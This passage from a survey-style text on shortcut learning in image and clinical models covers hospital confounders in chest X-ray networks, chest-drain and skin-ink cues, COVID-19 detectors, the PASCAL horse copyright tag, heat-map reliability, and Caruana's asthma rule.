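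Success on a challenge set rules out only the rival explanation it was designed to test. HANS covers only the thirty kinds of sentence that McCoy and colleagues thought of. The pictures that set shape against texture were not designed to test for local shape, and the suppression experiment was not published until seven years later.

Training many copies of a model partly overcomes this limit. When copies with equal scores disagree about new inputs, at least two rules must fit the training data, and a researcher can discover this without having identified either rule. In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of the standard ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of that increase reflects more mistakes, since the networks were right about only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs.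 However, copies that share a shortcut will not disagree. The hundred BERTs almost all agreed about the passive sentences and were nearly always wrong, which researchers discovered only because someone had thought to write such sentences.

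## Medical imaging: scores re-examined across hospitals and patient groups

The HANS sentences and the images of cats with elephant skin were artificial because ordinary test items could not separate the two explanations. In medicine, data from ordinary patients at another hospital can sometimes separate them, because that hospital treats the same diseases but has different scanners, admission rules and ways of labelling images. Testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data is called external validation. It can expose a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label. For example, if one hospital has far more pneumonia patients than another, a network that identifies the hospital can predict pneumonia without using evidence from the lungs.

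### A network that outscored radiologists

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) announced a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A program had labelled the X-rays by searching their written reports for 14 conditions.

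The test used 420 held-out X-rays from the same collection. Four Stanford radiologists labelled them without seeing the patients' histories. Rajpurkar and colleagues had no independent diagnosis to check the answers against, so they compared each radiologist, and the network, with the four others in turn. They used the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of one reader's pneumonia diagnoses that the other reader also made, and recall, R, is the share of the other reader's diagnoses that the first also made. The network's F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.435, and the radiologists' averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, barely excluding zero, and one of the four radiologists outscored the network with 0.442.

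The radiologists' average F1 of 0.387 includes their agreement with the network. Because F1 is the same whichever of two readers is the reference, we can remove that part: (4 × 0.387 − 0.435)/3 is about 0.37. The network therefore agreed with the radiologists somewhat better (0.435) than they agreed with one another (about 0.37). This is a narrower result than detecting pneumonia better than radiologists do, and it concerns X-rays from a single institution.

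### The same kind of network at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reproduced CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

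| Training hospital | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at the NIH scored 0.695. On the NIH's X-rays, the NIH network scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.717. Both networks were tested on the same X-rays in each comparison, so the difference cannot be due to one hospital having harder cases. Neither network scored significantly lower on Indiana's X-rays than on those from its own hospital, but only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a moderate drop.

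The network trained on both hospitals had by far the highest score on a mixed test set, 0.931. On each hospital's X-rays separately, it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Its advantage appeared only when the test involved comparing patients from different hospitals.

### Recognising the hospital

At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. After outside reviewers saw their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that ranked X-rays only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, without using the images. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set.

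To see where this comes from, let a be the share of the pneumonia X-rays that came from Mount Sinai, about 0.92, and b the share of the others that came from the NIH, about 0.80. The trivial model orders a pair correctly when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. It ties when both come from the same hospital. Its AUC is therefore

ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2 = 0.86

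We can do the same for a network that recognises the hospital and also reads the lungs. Suppose it ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ranks X-rays within each hospital as well as the jointly trained network did. It then gets all of the 74% of pairs with a Mount Sinai case and an NIH non-case right. In another 18% of pairs both X-rays are from Mount Sinai, in 6% both are from the NIH, and it gets the remaining 2% wrong. The AUC would be

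0.74 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.06 × 0.733 = 0.93

which matches the measured value. This agreement does not prove that the network worked this way. Mount Sinai's patients were older, with a mean age of 63 compared with 47, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to move. A network might have ranked their X-rays higher partly for medical reasons.

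Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

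Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model intended for one hospital could use the machine to help predict pneumonia.

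These results show that a network can recognise the hospital when researchers train it to. To test whether pneumonia networks also do this without being trained to, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at NIH (%) | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | AUC in Indiana |
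|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the network scored about the same on the mixed test set as in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the network's score rose on the mixed set but not in Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study, because the hospitals and labelling methods stayed the same and only the link between hospital and disease changed. The networks also used information other than the hospital, since in the last row sorting by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.76, compared with the network's 0.899.

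The Indiana scores also appear to fall as the imbalance grows, but the confidence intervals are wide (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the network in the last row). It is safer to conclude that the extra accuracy did not help in Indiana than that it did harm there. In the earlier comparison, the network trained on both hospitals even had the highest Indiana score of the three, although it also had the largest drop from its internal score.

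### Other reasons for a lower score elsewhere

Without the experiment on prevalence, the drop between hospitals would have been ambiguous. Some measures of performance fall merely because a disease is rarer. At a setting that caught 95% of cases, 48% of the X-rays that the Mount Sinai network flagged at home showed pneumonia, but only 1.1% of those it flagged in Indiana did. At home, its specificity, the share of healthy X-rays that it left unflagged, was 43.2%. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a disease rate of 1%, the share of flagged X-rays with pneumonia would be

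0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.568 × 0.99) = 0.017

So the rarity of pneumonia in Indiana accounts for nearly all of this fall. Within one hospital, rarity doesn't affect the AUC, because it compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of the number of each.

The AUC still depends on the labels and on the kind of patient. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other labels were stricter. A network that had learned the strict standard would score lower there even if it detected pneumonia without error. The patients differed too, since all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues say the study's main limitation is its lack of detailed patient information. They also point out that an external score can be higher than an internal one, for example if a doctor picked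 clear cases for the external test.

A model's performance can drop even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from the same institution, the second extending almost a year later. The AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend working out how the images and their labels were produced before collecting data or choosing a training method. This also helps interpret a drop, because a change in labelling practice and a change of scanner require different remedies.

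When *CheXNet* appeared, medical researchers already knew the danger of confounding, and they had tested networks for eye disease at several hospitals. But Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether networks for X-rays work on data from other hospitals. The specific alternative explanation, that a network could identify the hospital from almost any part of an X-ray and use that to predict pneumonia, seems to have been new.

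### Collapsed lungs before and after treatment

Confounders within a single hospital can be harder to notice. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A patient may have several X-rays taken with the drain in place, so a network can learn to associate drains with collapsed lungs. It would then do best on patients doctors have already diagnosed and treated.

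Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found signs of this in a reproduction of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were on X-rays without a chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the test X-rays by whether they showed a drain. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Four fifths of the cases had already been treated with a drain, although the untreated ones are the dangerous ones.

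These figures are not quite consistent. If all three were calculated from the same X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from using different labels for the overall figure. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large enough that the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion about untreated patients.

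It is less certain whether the network relied on drains. Lungs without a drain may have collapsed only slightly, which would make them harder to recognise. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a hip fracture network, which found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, although no shortcut was suspected.

Later work supports the drain explanation. Earlier studies had found that networks detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that the proportion of X-rays with a drain also differs between men and women. The performance gap between the sexes was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the data for drains. They conclude that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap. Some gap may remain, since a non-significant difference can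 still be real.

*CheXNet* includes an X-ray of a patient with both a collapsed lung and a chest tube. A heat map shows which areas contributed most to the network's prediction, and in the caption a practising radiologist wrote that the network detected "the abnormal lung". The tube is on the same side of the chest, so the map could not show which of the two the network had used. In November 2018, Zech and colleagues wrote that others had already noted the problem of tubes in the NIH collection. Anyone who relied on the collapsed-lung scores after that was overlooking the possibility that the network had detected chest tubes.

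External validation may not expose this shortcut, because doctors in other hospitals use chest drains too. Zech and colleagues make this point about chest drains and portable scanners. A model that relies on signs of common medical practice may do well at every hospital in a study and still fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung have not yet had a drain inserted.

### Ink on the skin

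Networks that diagnose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from magnified photographs had matched dermatologists in published tests. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink may be more common in photographs of melanomas than of harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the ink affected a network that European regulators had approved as a medical device. The study compared the same lesions with and without ink, using three image sets of 130 lesions each.

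Ink markings on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the network mistook more harmless moles for melanomas, which significantly reduced its specificity. Comparing the same moles with and without ink avoids a problem with the chest drain example, because the marked moles can't look more dangerous for some other reason.

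The experiment shows that the network responded to ink, but not how much of the earlier success against dermatologists depended on it. Working that out would require knowing how often ink appeared in those tests and on which moles. Ink could make a network less accurate even if nearly all of its original score came from features of the moles themselves.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source

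In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) pointed out that many of these groups had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. A typical dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly copied from scientific publications and websites, with the 112,120 NIH X-rays. The NIH X-rays date from 1992 to 2015, before the disease existed, so a network could have separated the two sets by any sign of an image's age.

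DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on this combination and tested them on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. The networks lost half their predictive performance. The same happened when the researchers trained networks on the Spanish X-rays and tested them on the original combination. The Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region, but the negative ones came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

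DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the new data, so excessive complexity was not the cause. Predicting only COVID-19, rather than many conditions at once, did not help either. The labels might also have meant different things in the two sets of images. Images chosen for publication probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained even when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

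Heat maps made to show what the networks were using often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, along with arrows and the edges of the image. A generative network then learned to alter X-rays from one group to resemble the other. It changed the markers and borders but also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, much as the disease would. So the training images also contained real medical signs that a network could learn.

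They then edited the X-rays. When they replaced a marker with one typical of the COVID-19 images, the networks gave COVID-19 a higher probability, and the reverse swap lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the picture, where it tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the probability. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat maps because they didn't change the patient's lungs.

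DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of that performance disappeared on new data, and some of the rest may have come from clues that both collections share, such as the patient's sex or position, or the direction of the X-ray beam. This conclusion assumes that confounders caused all of the lost performance. Their checks make that likely, but a network might also learn a real sign of disease in a form that is harder to recognise in images from another hospital's equipment. The networks clearly relied on markers, but the exact share of performance due to real signs of disease is uncertain.

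A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. It reports that both differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled. Neither shortcut appeared in three collections that medical professionals had curated, though those collections may still contain other clues, such as the markers that DeGrave and colleagues studied.

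This is the clearest medical imaging case of an overlooked alternative. Two years earlier, Zech and colleagues had used the same NIH collection to show that a network could recognise the source of an X-ray and use it to predict disease. A later section gives the number of COVID-19 studies with such problems.

### Race: a signal without an explanation

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, a result discussed in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025). *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this works with several kinds of scan, even though human experts cannot see the signals. Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations, and none accounted for the accuracy.

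Here researchers had a reliable score but no adequate explanation for it, whereas in the other cases they had an explanation and someone found an alternative. The cause may be something about the body, the way hospitals take and process images of different patients, or both.

The finding also raised concern that networks might use race when diagnosing disease. But even if a network can learn to predict race when trained to do so, one trained to diagnose pneumonia may not. And even if race can be recovered from the numbers that a diagnostic network computes, the network may not use it in its diagnosis. The same applies to information about the scanner or hospital.

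*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* separates the two questions for fetal ultrasound images. A typical network turns an image into a list of numbers, z, and its last layer multiplies z by a list of weights, w, for each possible answer. The researchers trained a network to recognise whether an image shows the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. They then froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer to identify the scanner from the same z. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.914, so z contained information about the scanner.

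To see whether the original task used this information, they compared the weights for a body part with those for a scanner, after reducing both to the main directions in which z varies:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

A value near 1 means the same features count as evidence for both answers, and a value near 0 means the answers depend on unrelated features. The values were close to 0, which suggests that the network hardly used information about the scanner to recognise body parts.

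As a check, the researchers built a biased training set in which most images of each body part came from a single scanner. For example, 658 of the 958 abdomen images came from one scanner model. The weights for body parts and scanners became more similar, as expected if the network had started to use the scanner. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the change could not be detected from the score. In a network that predicts premature birth, the weights were related to medically relevant factors such as the length of the cervix, but not to the scanner.

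A value near 0 is weaker evidence than the result of editing an image. Information about the scanner can be present in several forms, and the new last layer may have used one form while the original task used another. The comparison also covers only the last layer, although earlier layers may have mixed the effects of the scanner and the anatomy.

Achara and colleagues compare networks by the parts of the image they rely on. For example, they train one network to recognise a patient's sex and another to diagnose a disease from data in which sex and disease are unrelated. They then rank the regions of the image by their importance to each network and do the same for a third network, the one under examination. If its ranking is closer to that of the sex network than to that of the disease network, this suggests that it may use sex as a shortcut. They describe this evidence as correlational.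 They also cite tests in which medical networks contained information about age or sex but did not always make unfair predictions.

*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a network that classifies parts of breast X-rays, accounting for the relationships between race, age and breast density. The study found no significant association between race and missed abnormalities, but misses were more likely when there was architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. Error rates can therefore differ between racial groups because their mixes of findings differ, even if a network makes no use of race.

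### Remedies for known confounders

Researchers who know the confounder can often prevent a network from relying on it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several methods for doing this on chest X-rays. The disease was fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex. They selected the training images so that 95% showed either men with the disease or women without it. They then tested the networks on the collection's original test set, one where sex and disease were unrelated, and one where the link was reversed.

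The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations during training. The others change how the network learns. Several of them split its internal numbers into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for sex, and add a penalty if the two are related:

loss = classification error + λ D(z₁, z₂)

Here D is a measure of the dependence between the parts, such as distance correlation or mutual information, and λ sets its weight. An adversarial method instead trains the network to make sex unpredictable from its internal numbers.

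| Method | AUC, original test | AUC, link removed | AUC, link reversed | Sex recoverable from disease features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 |

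With ordinary training, the AUC fell below chance when the link was reversed, because the patient's sex now pointed to the wrong answer. Rebalancing alone prevented almost all of this drop. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the numbers the network used to diagnose the disease, compared with 50% for guessing. After rebalancing, the classifier was still right 67% of the time, even though the network's diagnoses had become nearly independent of the link between sex and disease. A network can therefore retain information that it has largely stopped relying on.

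The confounding was deliberately extreme. When Müller and Berens varied its strength in a set of handwritten digits, the remedies made little difference until about 85% of the training images followed the misleading pattern. Weaker confounding in hospital data may do less harm than these tables show, although some methods helped at lower levels in the X-ray data.

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) addressed several confounders at once. In one task, networks had to tell younger people from older ones by a brain scan, and both sex and the study that supplied the scan were linked to age in the training data. An ordinary network was right 96.3% of the time when these links held and 27.2% when they were reversed. Fay and colleagues' method, which also penalises mutual information, scored 84.2% and 82.8%, while rebalancing scored 91.8% and 81.9%. They emphasise how little their method's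 accuracy dropped, but rebalancing was more accurate when the confounders were unrelated to age (87.3% compared with 82.6%). However, rebalancing more than tripled the training set, which makes training slower.

### Confounders that nobody has listed

All of these remedies require someone to identify the confounder first, as Fay and colleagues acknowledge about their method. Rebalancing also requires a record of the confounder for each image. These remedies would not have helped with the inverted colours at Mount Sinai until someone had noticed the inversion.

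*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends examining the data before training a model, and provides programs that look for problems and select images for people to check. It warns that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcuts. For tissue slides, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of artificial intelligence in cancer diagnosis, recommends reporting results separately by features such as tumour stage, earlier treatment and scanner. Otherwise, a high overall AUC can hide failures on rare or aggressive cancers. If one hospital supplied most of the slides of a particular cancer, results would also need to be reported by hospital, since a model could predict the label from that hospital's staining and scanning.

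Such breakdowns work only for recorded features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that they miss differences in the image signal that hospitals don't write down. Another approach groups images by a network's internal numbers and looks for groups with many errors. The paper objects that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation, which could hide these groups. That may be true of some variation, but the ultrasound network kept enough information to identify the scanner even though it wasn't trained to.

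Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this approach with a standard clustering program that was given no information about chest drains. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, it found a high-error group in which 17% had a drain and a low-error group in which 84% did. A person comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, however, the program failed to separate cases the researchers already knew were different. Metal implants appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, although the network was much better at identifying X-rays as abnormal when they showed implants than when they showed worn joints.

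## Photo classifiers: what single decisions relied on

The clustering program that partly separated X-rays with and without chest drains compared whole groups of images. A heat map of a single image can also point to a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. This is how researchers found the source tags on the horse photographs in the 2007 collection, eight years later.

### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

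The photographs come from the PASCAL VOC challenge, an annual object-recognition competition that took its pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues write in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that the challenge had become the accepted benchmark for object detection. One task, according to Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, was to decide whether a picture contained any example of a class such as cars, people or dogs.

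Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on the 2007 test pictures. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that compares small patches of a picture with 256 typical patches. It summarises the differences for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, then adds up the results using learned weights. The other was a neural network already trained on ImageNet. (Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.)

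They measured average precision. A classifier ranks all the test pictures by how strongly it predicts "horse", and the measure reaches 100% if every picture with a horse comes before every picture without one. These scores come from the researchers' own runs, not from entries in the competition:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 |
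| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 |
| Chair | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Sofa | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 60.0 | 72.1 |

For horses, the two were almost equal. It would have been natural to conclude that both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

### From the score back to the pixels

Bach and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. A classifier calculates its score in steps, and the method works backwards through them, dividing the score among the numbers that produced it. If unit i contributed zᵢⱼ to unit j, and unit j has been assigned a share Rⱼ of the score, then unit i receives

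Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, if a unit with a share of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from its two inputs, those inputs get 6 and 2. At the end, every pixel p has a value Rₚ, and these values add up to the classifier's score f(x). Positive values count as evidence for the class and negative ones as evidence against it.

With the Fisher vector classifier, positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, leaving a divisor close to zero. Bach and colleagues added a constant to prevent this, so the pixel values no longer add up exactly. To check that the heat maps were still meaningful, they replaced parts of each picture with random content. The score fell faster when they started with the parts the map ranked highest than when they chose parts at random.

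### A tag in the corner

On a photograph of a horse, the neural network's heat map highlighted the animal. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted almost only the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. The average map for many horse pictures highlighted the same corner.

Removing the tag from a photo changed the classifier's answer, and so did pasting the tag onto a picture of a car. The removal hardly affected the neural network, so it had not simply spoiled the picture. The car stood on a green meadow, but the meadow alone was not enough to make the classifier answer "horse" before the tag was added.

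These edits to individual pictures show that the tag could decide the answer, but not how much of the 80.5% depended on it. The tag cannot explain the whole result, because a rule based only on tags would miss the four fifths of horse pictures without one. Many of these untagged pictures came from show-jumping events, and the heat maps for those often highlighted the hurdles.

In hindsight, the scores held a small clue that something was helping the older classifier with horses. The neural network was 12 points better on average but only one point better for horses. However, the gap was even smaller for chairs and sofas, and Lapuschkin and colleagues link this to the many pictures of living rooms that show several kinds of furniture together. Someone could have seen the scores and looked for a cue, but couldn't have told from them what it was.

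Researchers had already speculated at PASCAL workshops about how much classifiers used an object's surroundings. That might have led someone to suspect that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water under boats, which it did. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". But thinking about surroundings would not have led anyone to suspect a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that people hardly ever look through all 9,963 pictures in the collection, and that those who see some of them are looking for the objects. That helps explain why no one thought of the tag, even though it was visible in the pictures.

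### Sorting the heat maps

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It shrinks the maps to a common size, links each one to those most similar to it, and looks for well-separated groups. In the horse pictures, it found four groups: one centred on a horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

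SpRAy also revealed a problem with the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two classifiers. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the edges. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked at heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

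### Marks that stand out anyway

A heat map might highlight a tag because it is sharp and bright, whether or not the classifier had learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* on 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on pictures in which a pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the animal. For a second group, the watermark appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it did not help. A third group trained on pictures without watermarks.

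All three groups produced much the same heat maps. On test pictures with a watermark, the marked area received about twice the average importance, even from networks trained on pictures without watermarks. The researchers tried five ways of making the maps, including two versions of the method used on the horses. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%.

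The networks did differ in their test scores. Those trained with informative watermarks had an AUC of 0.92 on pictures similar to their training set, but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks scored about 0.89 in both cases. So a heat map could have suggested that both groups had learned the shortcut, when only the first had.

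This makes the heat maps weaker evidence in the horse case, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the edits. It also doesn't fully explain the maps. If the tag had been highlighted only because it stood out, it would probably have been highlighted in the neural network's map too, but that map highlighted the horse. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers differed and the researchers used a different version of the method for each. Clark and colleagues tested only one general type of network, with each method's standard settings, so other combinations of network and settings may do better.

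Even a network that uses a highlighted mark may not be using it as a shortcut. If a pale watermark covers part of a cat, a good network may need to detect the watermark in order to correct for it. A heat map would not show whether the network was doing this or treating the watermark as a sign of a dog. Telling the two apart requires a test such as removing the mark or adding it to pictures of the other class, as was done with the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

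### Brightness and the story of the tanks

Some cues, such as overall brightness, have no particular location in a picture, so an ordinary heat map has no specific region to highlight. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in a collection and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class. When the researchers measured the importance of brightness separately, four of the five methods gave it more weight in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained.

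A well-known story about neural networks involves such a cue. An army is said to have trained a network to detect tanks in photographs, and it did very well. Then someone noticed that the pictures with tanks showed one kind of weather and those without tanks showed another, which meant the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The tank story is probably a legend. It usually comes without a named dataset or a report by the people who supposedly ran the experiment, so there is nothing to check. But similar errors are well documented. The Fisher vector classifier relied partly on the sky to recognise aeroplanes, and the brightness experiment shows that a network can learn a difference in lighting if the training pictures contain one. These results make the story plausible but are not evidence that it happened.

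### A rule that doctors could read

In the horse case, someone had to recognise what was in the highlighted corner. Readable rules make it easier to see what a model relied on. In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a program that learned readable rules produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

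The pattern in the data was real. As Caruana (2017) explains, doctors considered pneumonia in asthmatics very dangerous, so they treated these patients aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment lowered their risk below that of other patients.

The danger came from the plan to treat low-risk patients outside hospital, which is described in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients die with intensive treatment, but that 20% of asthmatics would die without it. The records contain only the first two figures. A model that learns them will predict accurately on a held-out test, but it will also recommend sending home the patients who most need to stay.

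The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method, instead. Caruana infers that the networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too, since the rule program had found it in the same kind of data, but nobody observed the pattern in the networks themselves.

The alternative explanation was easier to find here than in the horse photographs because the rule was written in words and contradicted what doctors knew. Doctors could also explain the rule because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. Confirming their explanation by experiment would be harder than cutting a tag out of a photograph, because it would mean withholding intensive care from asthmatics. Caruana notes that collecting the right data on these patients would be unethical.

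A readable model also doesn't protect against a misleading rule that sounds reasonable. Caruana asks what other bad patterns the networks might have learned that the rule program missed. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that a later readable model revealed more, including associations of chest pain and heart disease with a lower risk. He considers this model good for a health insurer, which needs to know what will happen under normal care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

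### Models trained without labels

All of these models learned from examples with known answers. In unsupervised learning, a model looks for patterns in data without such answers. One use is anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal items look like and flags those that differ.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined whether anomaly detection models flag items for the right reason. People had marked the abnormal pixels in each test image, so the researchers could compare them with the pixels the heat map highlighted. If a model correctly flags a scratched metal part but the map highlights the background, the answer is a Clever Hans error, even though it counts as a success in the model's score. Every model in the study made some of these errors, and the errors differed between models. Combining the models reduced the problem and improved the results, presumably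 because they did not all depend on the same wrong cues.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) extends the claim to unsupervised learning in general. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The paper describes itself as the first to show that these effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, though the 2020 study had already reported this for anomaly detection. Its main concern is that a flaw in one unsupervised model could affect the many systems built on it.

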